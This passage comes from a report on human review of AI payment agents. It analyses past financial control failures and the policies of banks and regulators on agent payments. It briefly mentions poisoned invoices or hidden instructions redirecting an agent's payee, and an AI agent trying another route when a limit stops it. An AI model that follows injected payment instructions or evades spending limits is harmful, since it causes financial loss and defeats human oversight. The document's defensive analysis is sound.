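| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million lost | 89 minutes of emails, then 45 minutes of trading | Staff didn't act on the emails and were slow to stop the orders |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million lost | About 14 minutes | A trader overrode warnings, then noticed the error |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Almost $900 million sent by mistake | Until the last approval | Three people approved |
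| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion stolen | Until the last signature | Signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $81 million stolen | Thursday night to Tuesday morning | Queries met a weekend, and a bank lifted its own hold |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | About $182 million lost | About a day | Nobody stopped a public proposal |
| Compound, 2021 | About $50 million lost | About a week | The delay held back the repair |
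| Compound, 2024 | About $24 million at stake | About two days | The two sides settled before the transfer |

### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

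Knight used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, the company installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

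On 1 August, between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million.

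Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened, so slow detection explains little of what happened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault as the eighth.

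These orders have to reach the market almost immediately, so a suitable control would have been an aggregate limit that stopped the router automatically, not a review window. At the morning's average rate, Knight acquired about $2.5 million in unwanted positions per second, so an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, and Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid false alarms. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in under 90 seconds.

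Knight could easily have held the software change for review. It began installing the code on 27 July, five days before anyone used it, and the review would only have required a second technician to compare the eight servers. The SEC concludes that a written procedure requiring this check could have prevented the loss. A treasury can likewise put each new version of its payment agent in a slow tier, even if the agent's ordinary payments go out immediately.

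Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011. One of its trading desks used data from a weekend test to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders. In October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million over the later failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

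### Citigroup's single box of 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, a British financial regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

A missing data feed made the mistake look correct. Without a price for the index, the program used −1, so the box where the trader checked the total displayed −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

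At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed with one click without scrolling through the list. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

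| Stage | Orders stopped | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's entry | None | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on single orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of what the trader had entered, before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The soft warnings had stopped none of the orders, but automatic limits had stopped most of them.

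The monitoring staff didn't stop the orders either. Because of staff leave, the responsible desk had handed its work at 8:48 to another desk, which normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it did not escalate them. While the market fell, the desk's staff were telephoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. A treasury that tests its reviewers only on ordinary working days would miss this kind of weakness.

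The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. London adopted the same limit 11 days after the incident.

A review window might have helped less than one would expect. The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a separate risk screen, which showed that the bank had sold far more shares than planned. While orders waited in a 15-minute queue, none would have executed, so the risk screen would have looked normal. The queue would have needed its own display of how the orders would change the bank's position.

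Slow release did limit the damage, because the trading program was set to spread each order over the rest of the day and the first sales exposed the error while most of the basket was still unsold. A treasury moving $50 million between its own accounts could similarly send $1 million first and check that it arrives in the right place. This works less well for a payment to a suspected fraudster, because the first instalment may be impossible to recover.

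Citigroup's program also had a safeguard that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident two years later. A temporary increase in a payment limit should therefore expire automatically.

### Citibank and Revlon: three approvals of one mistake

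On 11 August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. It meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also repaid the whole loan, sending almost $900 million of its own money.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. The bank's software treated the interest as part of a larger transaction, and staff had to fill in three separate fields to keep the rest of the money inside the bank. They filled in only one, and the trial court later found that all three approvers had believed this was enough. The software did warn that money would leave the bank, but the approvers expected the interest to leave, and the same warning would have appeared if all three fields had been filled in correctly.

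Staff discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, but others who had received more than $500 million refused. In February 2021 the trial court let them keep it under a New York rule that sometimes allows creditors to keep mistaken payments of money they are owed. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, 28 months after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

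The payment went through an approval gate, and all three approvers said yes. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding of the software would not have helped. A program that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have shown that the total was more than 100 times too large. The experiments with stated consequences suggest that showing the approvers that total in one sentence might also have worked.

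Staff found the error within a day but, as at Citigroup, after the money had moved. An overnight hold would have prevented the loss only if somebody had checked the queued payments against what the bank owed.

### Bybit's false display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Its staff were making a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed the transaction. The page displayed the transfer they expected, but their signatures approved a different instruction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

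Each signature at Bybit applied to one exact transaction, which nobody altered afterwards, but this didn't help because the signers had no reliable view of what the transaction was. More signatures would have added little protection if every signer had relied on the same page. A second program, built and run separately, could have decoded the instruction and displayed it on another device.

The kind of action was also a clue. The instruction was disguised as a transfer, but it replaced the code that controlled the wallet, which a company seldom needs to do. If Bybit's wallet had sent code changes to a delayed tier and let ordinary transfers through, the supposed transfer would have appeared in the queue for code changes. Somebody would still have had to notice it there, but that is much easier than spotting one wrong address in a long list.

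A treasury faces the same risk if the system that runs the agent also produces the approval page. An intruder who controls that system can show the treasurer a $50,000 invoice from a known supplier while preparing a payment to someone else. Banks can reduce this risk by sending the payee and amount from their own records directly to the treasurer's phone.

### Bangladesh Bank's unanswered queries

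In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held its dollars. The most detailed timeline comes from Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) against the Philippine bank RCBC and others, which gives only one side's allegations. RCBC has contested the case. When a New York court allowed part of it to proceed, RCBC pointed out that the ruling was not a finding of liability, according to Marianas Variety's *Philippine bank at center of cyber heist appeals New York court loss*.

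| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 8:55 to 10:30 p.m., Dhaka | Hackers send 36 orders worth nearly $1 billion |
| Thursday 11:26 p.m. to Friday 12:02 a.m., Dhaka | The New York Fed pays four orders to accounts at RCBC, $81 million in total |
| Friday 5 February, about 7 p.m., Manila | RCBC freezes the accounts, then lifts the freeze about 45 minutes later |
| Saturday 6 February, Dhaka | Bangladesh Bank discovers the fraud |
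| Monday 8 February, 5:05 p.m., Dhaka | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC to stop the payments |
| Tuesday 9 February, 9:11 a.m., Manila | RCBC reads the requests |
| Tuesday 10:24 to 11:37 a.m., Manila | About $58.2 million leaves the accounts |
| Tuesday 3:31 p.m., Manila | RCBC freezes the accounts again |

The hackers timed the orders around a weekend and a public holiday. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so the orders arrived in New York on a working morning, just after staff in Dhaka had gone home for two days. The following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. The hackers had also disabled a printer that normally printed a record of each order.

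The New York Fed had several chances to stop the money. It first rejected 35 orders because they didn't name the intermediary banks, and the hackers corrected and resent them within hours. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), citing officials on both sides, reports that the Fed stopped 30 the second time and paid five. The complaint counts the orders slightly differently. The Fed had held the 30 for a sanctions check, and nobody suspected fraud until later. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Bentley that the four successful payments went to individuals, which was rare for a central bank, and that the same names appeared on some of the blocked orders.

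The fifth payment, for $20 million, went to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The receiving bank noticed the unusually large sum and the misspelling of "Foundation" as "Fundation", and returned the money. This was the only review in the case that worked as intended, and it took place after the Fed had paid but before the recipient could use the money.

Fed staff asked Bangladesh Bank about the payments on Thursday and again on Friday, but the Fed didn't wait for the answers. Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery* describes an internal document that mentions two messages from the Fed, dated 4 February, about "doubtful" instructions. According to the Inquirer's *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account*, Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, asked why the Fed had requested confirmation of all 35 orders but executed five before receiving any. *Bangladesh reserve heist*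 reports that the Fed's chief lawyer defended its procedures, explaining that they screened for sanctions and "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer".

Sending a query while the payment goes out protects the money no better than the notice in an immediate tier. An approval gate on every payment the Fed had queried would have saved the $81 million. It would also have delayed any genuine payments among them by several days, which would usually be acceptable for orders that someone already doubted.

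The first payment left late on Thursday night in Dhaka, and the central bank's staff discovered the fraud on Saturday, so a veto window of four or even 24 hours would have closed too early. A 48-hour window would have lasted until late on Saturday, but New York was by then closed for the weekend, and an objection might have reached nobody. The two institutions shared only four working days a week, Monday to Thursday. When the person who objects and the person who cancels work in different countries, the timer should count only the hours when both are at work.

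RCBC had a better chance to save the money. The four accounts had been open for almost nine months with $500 each and no transactions when a manager in Manila noticed tens of millions of dollars arriving on Friday. According to the complaint, the bank froze the accounts that evening. Senior staff lifted the freeze after consulting the manager of the branch that had opened the accounts, who said the customers were wealthy and had expected the transfers.

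About $58.2 million, or 72% of the stolen money, was still in those accounts on Tuesday morning. Keeping the freeze over the long weekend would have protected all of it. RCBC's systems had been logged off the international payment-message network since Sunday, so the bank did not read Monday's stop requests until Tuesday. It forwarded them to the same branch, and by the time it froze the accounts again that afternoon, less than $70,000 was left.

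The complaint alleges that bank staff took part in the theft. If so, more careful procedures might not have been enough. But anyone reviewing a suspicious payment can make the mistake of asking the person who arranged it for reassurance. A treasury could let one person place a hold immediately but require someone outside the department that started the payment to lift it. Recovering the money has taken far longer than any hold would have. *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025) reports that a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025, more than nine years after the theft.

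### Beanstalk's day of public notice

The blockchain project Beanstalk let its members put an urgent proposal into effect after one day if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. In April 2022, an attacker published a harmful proposal and waited the required day. Then, in a single transaction, he used a flash loan to acquire enough votes, passed the proposal and stole the project's money.

Anyone could have read the proposal during that day, but it caused little alarm because it had hardly any support, and most unpopular proposals fail on their own. The attacker's decisive votes appeared only at the moment of execution, so the waiting period ended before members could see that the proposal would pass.

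Compound's timelock also delays execution after the vote. With a similar two-day delay, Beanstalk's members would have seen that a strange proposal had suddenly passed, and a guardian could have cancelled it.

The equivalent in a treasury queue would be a payment whose account number the agent fills in a minute before release. A treasury can prevent this by starting the review window only after every detail is fixed, which EBL-Core requires before a decision.

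### Compound's two delays

In September 2021, Compound's members approved a change to how the lending service paid rewards to users. The new code had a fault that let some users claim far more than they were due. Developers soon understood the problem, but nobody could switch off the rewards. Any repair had to go through the usual week of proposal, vote and timelock.

The loss grew during the week that the repair was delayed. In that time, someone called an ordinary public function that sent more reward tokens to the faulty program, which put tens of millions of dollars more at risk. The timelock had first given members two days to find the fault, but nobody did, and it then delayed the repair.

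Compound had a guardian that could pause some functions, such as new borrowing, but not rewards. The power to pause rewards would have changed the outcome, and using it would have cost honest users at most a week of rewards. This supports applying restrictions immediately while other changes wait.

Letting one person install a repair immediately would have been riskier. Knight's technicians were able to do that, and their hurried repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

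The same timelock was more useful in July 2024. A group of token holders proposed moving about $24 million of Compound's tokens into an investment product it had created. Opponents called the proposal an attack on the treasury, while the group considered it a legitimate use of its votes. The proposal passed narrowly on 28 July and entered the queue.

The tokens didn't move, because the two sides negotiated during the delay and the group agreed to cancel the proposal in return for work on a new product that would pay Compound's token holders. In an immediate tier, the tokens would have left as soon as the vote ended, and Compound would have had to bargain for their return. The delay gave both sides a reason to settle, because the group didn't yet have the tokens and its opponents couldn't be sure of stopping the transfer.

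Whether the review succeeded depends on how one views the proposal. If it was an attack, the delay prevented a loss, but the attackers still gained something by negotiating. If it was legitimate, a minority used the delay to obstruct a vote it had lost. Such disputes are less common in company treasuries because a manager can usually settle them, but a supplier and a controller who disagree about an invoice could use a review window in the same way.

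### What selected failures leave out

None of these losses came from an AI agent. No regulator's order, court ruling or official post-mortem appears to document in comparable detail a loss caused by an agent with a wallet or payment access. The Knight and Citigroup cases are the closest parallels, because software carried out a wrong instruction faster than staff reacted. Unlike those programs, an AI agent might try another route when a limit stops it.

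Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. The 97 emails at Knight stand out now, but the SEC doesn't report how many similar messages staff received on days when nothing went wrong. If there were hundreds every morning, reading each one might have been a poor use of their time, and software that picked out the unusual ones would have been a better remedy. The suggested remedies call for the same caution, because choosing a limit or a delay that would have stopped a known mistake is much easier than choosing one beforehand that doesn't also stop thousands of good payments.

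The main limitation is that these incidents became public mostly because review failed. Regulators investigate large losses, but a company has little reason to announce that its treasurer cancelled a false invoice. The public record would show the same seven failures whether reviewers had stopped three of ten harmful actions (a catch rate q of 0.3) or 693 of 700 (a q of 0.99).

Even the successful reviews in these cases are known only because something else went wrong. The New York Fed stopped 30 fraudulent orders worth most of a billion dollars, and a bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million because of a spelling mistake. If the Fed had also stopped the other five orders, there would have been no lawsuit or congressional inquiry, and perhaps no public account of the attempt.

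## What banks, regulators and finance teams say they require

In October 2026, several large American financial firms announced how they would treat outside AI agents, which the customer chooses and the firm doesn't control. Three firms barred them from moving money, one wants a person to approve their payments, and one allows them at the customer's risk. None announced a delayed or veto-based tier.

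| Firm | Position | Effect on an outside agent's payment |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts | Blocked |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money | Blocked |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access and believes a person should approve money leaving an account | Waits for approval |
| Wells Fargo | From 24 November 2026, customers use agents at their own risk | Goes out as if the customer had made it |

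The trigger appears to have been Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September, according to a legal update in the National Law Review. Banks feared that customers would give such assistants their passwords and tell them to manage household cash. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share account data with outside services, as long as the access is read-only.

Schwab's chief executive told Bloomberg that the firm blocks such attempts to move money 10 to 20 times a week. Firms seldom publish these counts, but the number doesn't show how many of the transfers were harmful, and customers may have wanted some of them.

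Bank of America in effect requires human approval for payments made by AI agents. The Paypers, citing a CNBC interview, reports that the bank will keep its limits until it has settled who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank also wants to avoid customers being unable to trace money an agent has moved. It isn't clear whether a person would have to approve each payment or could authorise a series in advance. Even approving each payment doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, since three people at Citibank approved the mistaken Revlon payment.

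### Why a bank might prefer a ban to a delay

The security argument for a ban is that a bank can't distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer. The agent has the same permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did, so the bank can't put its payments in a slower tier. This is a good reason to require agents to use their own login, but a weaker reason to forbid agent payments altogether, because a bank could give that login a low limit and a review window.

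Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

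A review window would help against a thief or a manipulated agent, but it wouldn't keep deposits at the bank, because a customer who wants 4% interest has no reason to cancel the transfer. A bank that feared only fraud might have chosen a delay for new payees, but one that also feared losing deposits would prefer a ban. The bans fit both motives, so they don't show that banks consider delays ineffective.

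Competitors such as Robinhood and Coinbase have made the opposite choice and let agents manage customers' investments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* The article quotes a critic who thinks banks underestimate how readily customers will move their money to such services.

American law may eventually settle how agents get access to bank accounts. In 2024, the federal consumer finance regulator issued a rule requiring banks to share account data through dedicated interfaces, but a court blocked its enforcement and the regulator is now rewriting it. According to the National Law Review, a final rule confirming these interfaces would probably give banks a legal basis for admitting agents with their own permissions. A bank could then apply tiers to agents without slowing the customer's own payments.

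### Who bears the loss

Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer. The bank says it has no duty to monitor agents, but it can restrict their access at any time. JPMorgan bans customers from giving agents access, and from January 2027 its terms treat a customer who does so anyway as having authorised everything the agent does.

These terms also affect who has a reason to review payments. A bank that bears the loss from a harmful payment has a financial reason to check. If the contract puts the whole loss on the customer, the bank saves little by stopping the payment, and the customer has to pay for any review. Officials have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but think the law on customer authorisation and liability may need clarifying, so it's uncertain how far such clauses will hold.

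American Express will cover errors involving AI agents that use its tools, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Customers can set rules such as buying a product if it costs less than $300. This is an immediate tier with a threshold, so it also needs a cap on total spending. American Express can offer this cover more easily than a bank could for instant transfers, because card payments can often be reversed.

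The October announcements mainly concern personal accounts. A corporate treasury agent normally reaches the bank through an interface built for companies, with its own login, so the bans may not affect it. But the National Law Review suggests that banks consider adding agent clauses to their treasury management agreements too. A company with a clause like Wells Fargo's in its agreement would probably bear the loss if a poisoned invoice led its agent to send $50,000 to a thief.

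The same legal update advises banks to make sure they can act when a customer withdraws an agent's access, for example by replacing login details and resetting registered devices. A treasury should find out how long its bank needs for this and count it as part of the containment time, because the agent can keep submitting payments in the meantime.

### The six banks' principles

Three weeks before the bans, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published the paper *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Its five principles are transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability (different companies' systems should work together). The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to a detailed summary in Greek, InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026).

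The paper covers purchases by consumers from merchants, which leaves out most of what a corporate treasury does. It includes purchases the customer approves at the end and purchases an agent completes after a single instruction. As InfoCom describes them, the principles contain no waiting period, veto or default for a customer who doesn't answer. They mainly cover whether the customer gave permission and who pays if something goes wrong.

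The banks propose that liability reflect where the risk or error entered the transaction. For instance, if an agent's provider let a hidden instruction change the payee, the provider would bear more of the loss than the merchant. At present, "there is unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", according to a passage from the paper quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

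Assigning liability this way requires good records. The banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A treasury could use such a record to tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or a person gave it the wrong ones. The record would need further entries to show whether anyone reviewed the payment during a delay or veto window.

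The paper also warns about agents that enter card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026). The second risk also applies to corporate treasuries. If an agent chooses an instant transfer because it is cheaper than a card, the company loses the chance to dispute the payment, so it should decide which payment systems the agent may use.

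ING's own service is stricter than the principles require. ING describes an AI assistant that can complete a purchase, but the customer "reviews and approves before anything happens". The six banks plan a further paper on how to apply the principles, which may be more specific about when a customer has to approve.

### What payment companies recommend

Companies that sell payment technology mostly favour letting software handle routine payments and sending unusual ones to staff. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* draws on interviews with executives from Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c. The executives expect software to act within limits that people set. A transaction would go to an employee partly on the basis of large sums, unfamiliar activity or conflicting information.

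The executives also sensibly want evidence that a system performs well before a company gives it more authority. But their companies sell payment processing or automation, so they benefit when customers automate more. Their advice also depends on employees having time to examine exceptions. If 2% of 5,000 monthly payments are unusual, staff have to examine 100 a month, or about five each working day. If the agent becomes less accurate and 10% are unusual, that rises to about 25 a day, more than twice what the treasurer in the earlier example could check in an hour.

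Visa's *AI agents and security* describes an agent that triggers a supplier payment just when it is due, in a way that is traceable and meets compliance requirements. But one Visa executive expects humans to stay involved for some time and wants continuous checks on agents' behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*.

Better evidence for treasuries may come from HSBC Australia, which is testing payments made by agents on corporate clients' commercial cards. East & Partners, a research firm, reports that the bank describes its aims as clear accountability and strong controls. Useful results would include how many payments the agents made, how many were referred to a person and how quickly that person responded.

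### American guidance on models

US banks manage the risks of their statistical models under guidance from the federal banking agencies. The agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. SR 26-2 therefore sets no delay or veto for payment agents, and no default outcome for when a reviewer does not respond.

Banks still need controls for agents excluded from the guidance. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, cites a footnote that refers banks to their broader risk management for systems outside the guidance's scope. It also describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

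The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software. In a typical tiered system, the guidance could therefore exclude both the AI agent that proposes a payment and the program that assigns the tier by amount and payee. It might still cover a statistical model that scores each payment for fraud risk. A bank that applied its model rules only where the guidance does could test the fraud score thoroughly but leave the cancel button untested.

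The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including agents. Hsu, a former acting head of one of the agencies, and colleagues warn that a serious incident could force regulators to respond before the industry has a common way of describing agents. They expect rules written under such pressure to be crude and to hold back useful systems.

GOLDAi wants banks to authorise each important action outside the AI model, under rules that an auditor can later rerun. It doesn't count reviewers as an independent check if they approve by reflex or lack time or information. Both points agree with the evidence from agent designs and approval logs. However, its founder discloses that she has a prototype and a pending patent for parts of this approach, and the submission includes no comparison with other methods.

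The submission also highlights a case study in the Financial Stability Board's draft report, in which an agent proposes fraud detection rules and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. Reviewing a few rules takes much less time than reviewing every payment they affect, and a treasury could similarly have staff approve changes to its list of approved payees.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

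Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions automation bias. It doesn't set a waiting period or, for most systems, specify what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Except in some policing and border control uses, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is an approval gate with two reviewers, which EU lawmakers did not require for payments.

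Most treasury payments probably don't fall under Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying a company's suppliers. The list does include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so an agent that decided whether to give a sole trader 60 days to pay might be covered. It also includes some decisions about employees. An agent that set bonuses from staff performance data could be high-risk, while one that only paid salaries that managers had approved probably wouldn't be.

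EU lawmakers have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, as GOLDAi reports.

If a company used Article 14 as a voluntary standard, the power to override an instant payment would be useful only before release. This supports adding a review window or a gate, though the article prescribes neither.

### Singapore's guidance

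Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government released in January 2026, recommends limiting what agents can access and deciding in advance which actions must wait for human approval. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, are an obvious case.

The framework is voluntary, so a company could still choose a veto tier for supplier payments that are easy to delay. It would then have to explain why it lets potentially irreversible payments go out without anyone's approval. It could use the break-even formula to justify this if harmful payments are rare and blocking a good one is expensive.

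The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions in November 2025. These would affect a company's bank more directly than its treasury. Each institution would base its controls for an AI system on an assessment of how much harm the system could do, how complex it is and how heavily the institution relies on it. This leaves the choice between a delay and a gate to the institution.

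### Surveys of trust and authority

Surveys suggest that most consumers don't want an AI agent to make payments for them. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 50% of Americans had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay. In a Harris Poll survey that Visa commissioned in May 2026, 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments. The figure rose to 61% when Visa secured the transaction, a result that favors Visa's own product.

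Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. This figure may be lower because of the wording, since "autonomously" rules out a final approval that "shop and pay" allows. Mastercard also reports that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents make more purchases.

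None of these surveys asked finance chiefs how much authority they give payment agents. Consumers' answers are a poor substitute because shoppers risk their own money on occasional purchases, while finance chiefs handle thousands of payments and can assign staff to review them. A useful survey would ask for the largest payment an agent may release alone, the agent's daily limit and what happens when no reviewer responds. It would also need to separate companies that already use agents from those only considering them.

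Even good survey answers would describe policy and intentions, and reviewers may behave differently. A finance chief could truthfully report that staff approve every payment above $10,000, even if they spend only two seconds on each. Most of Anthropic's testers likewise approved the dangerous command, although nothing could run without their approval. A survey could reduce this problem by asking each company for last month's figures from its approval log.
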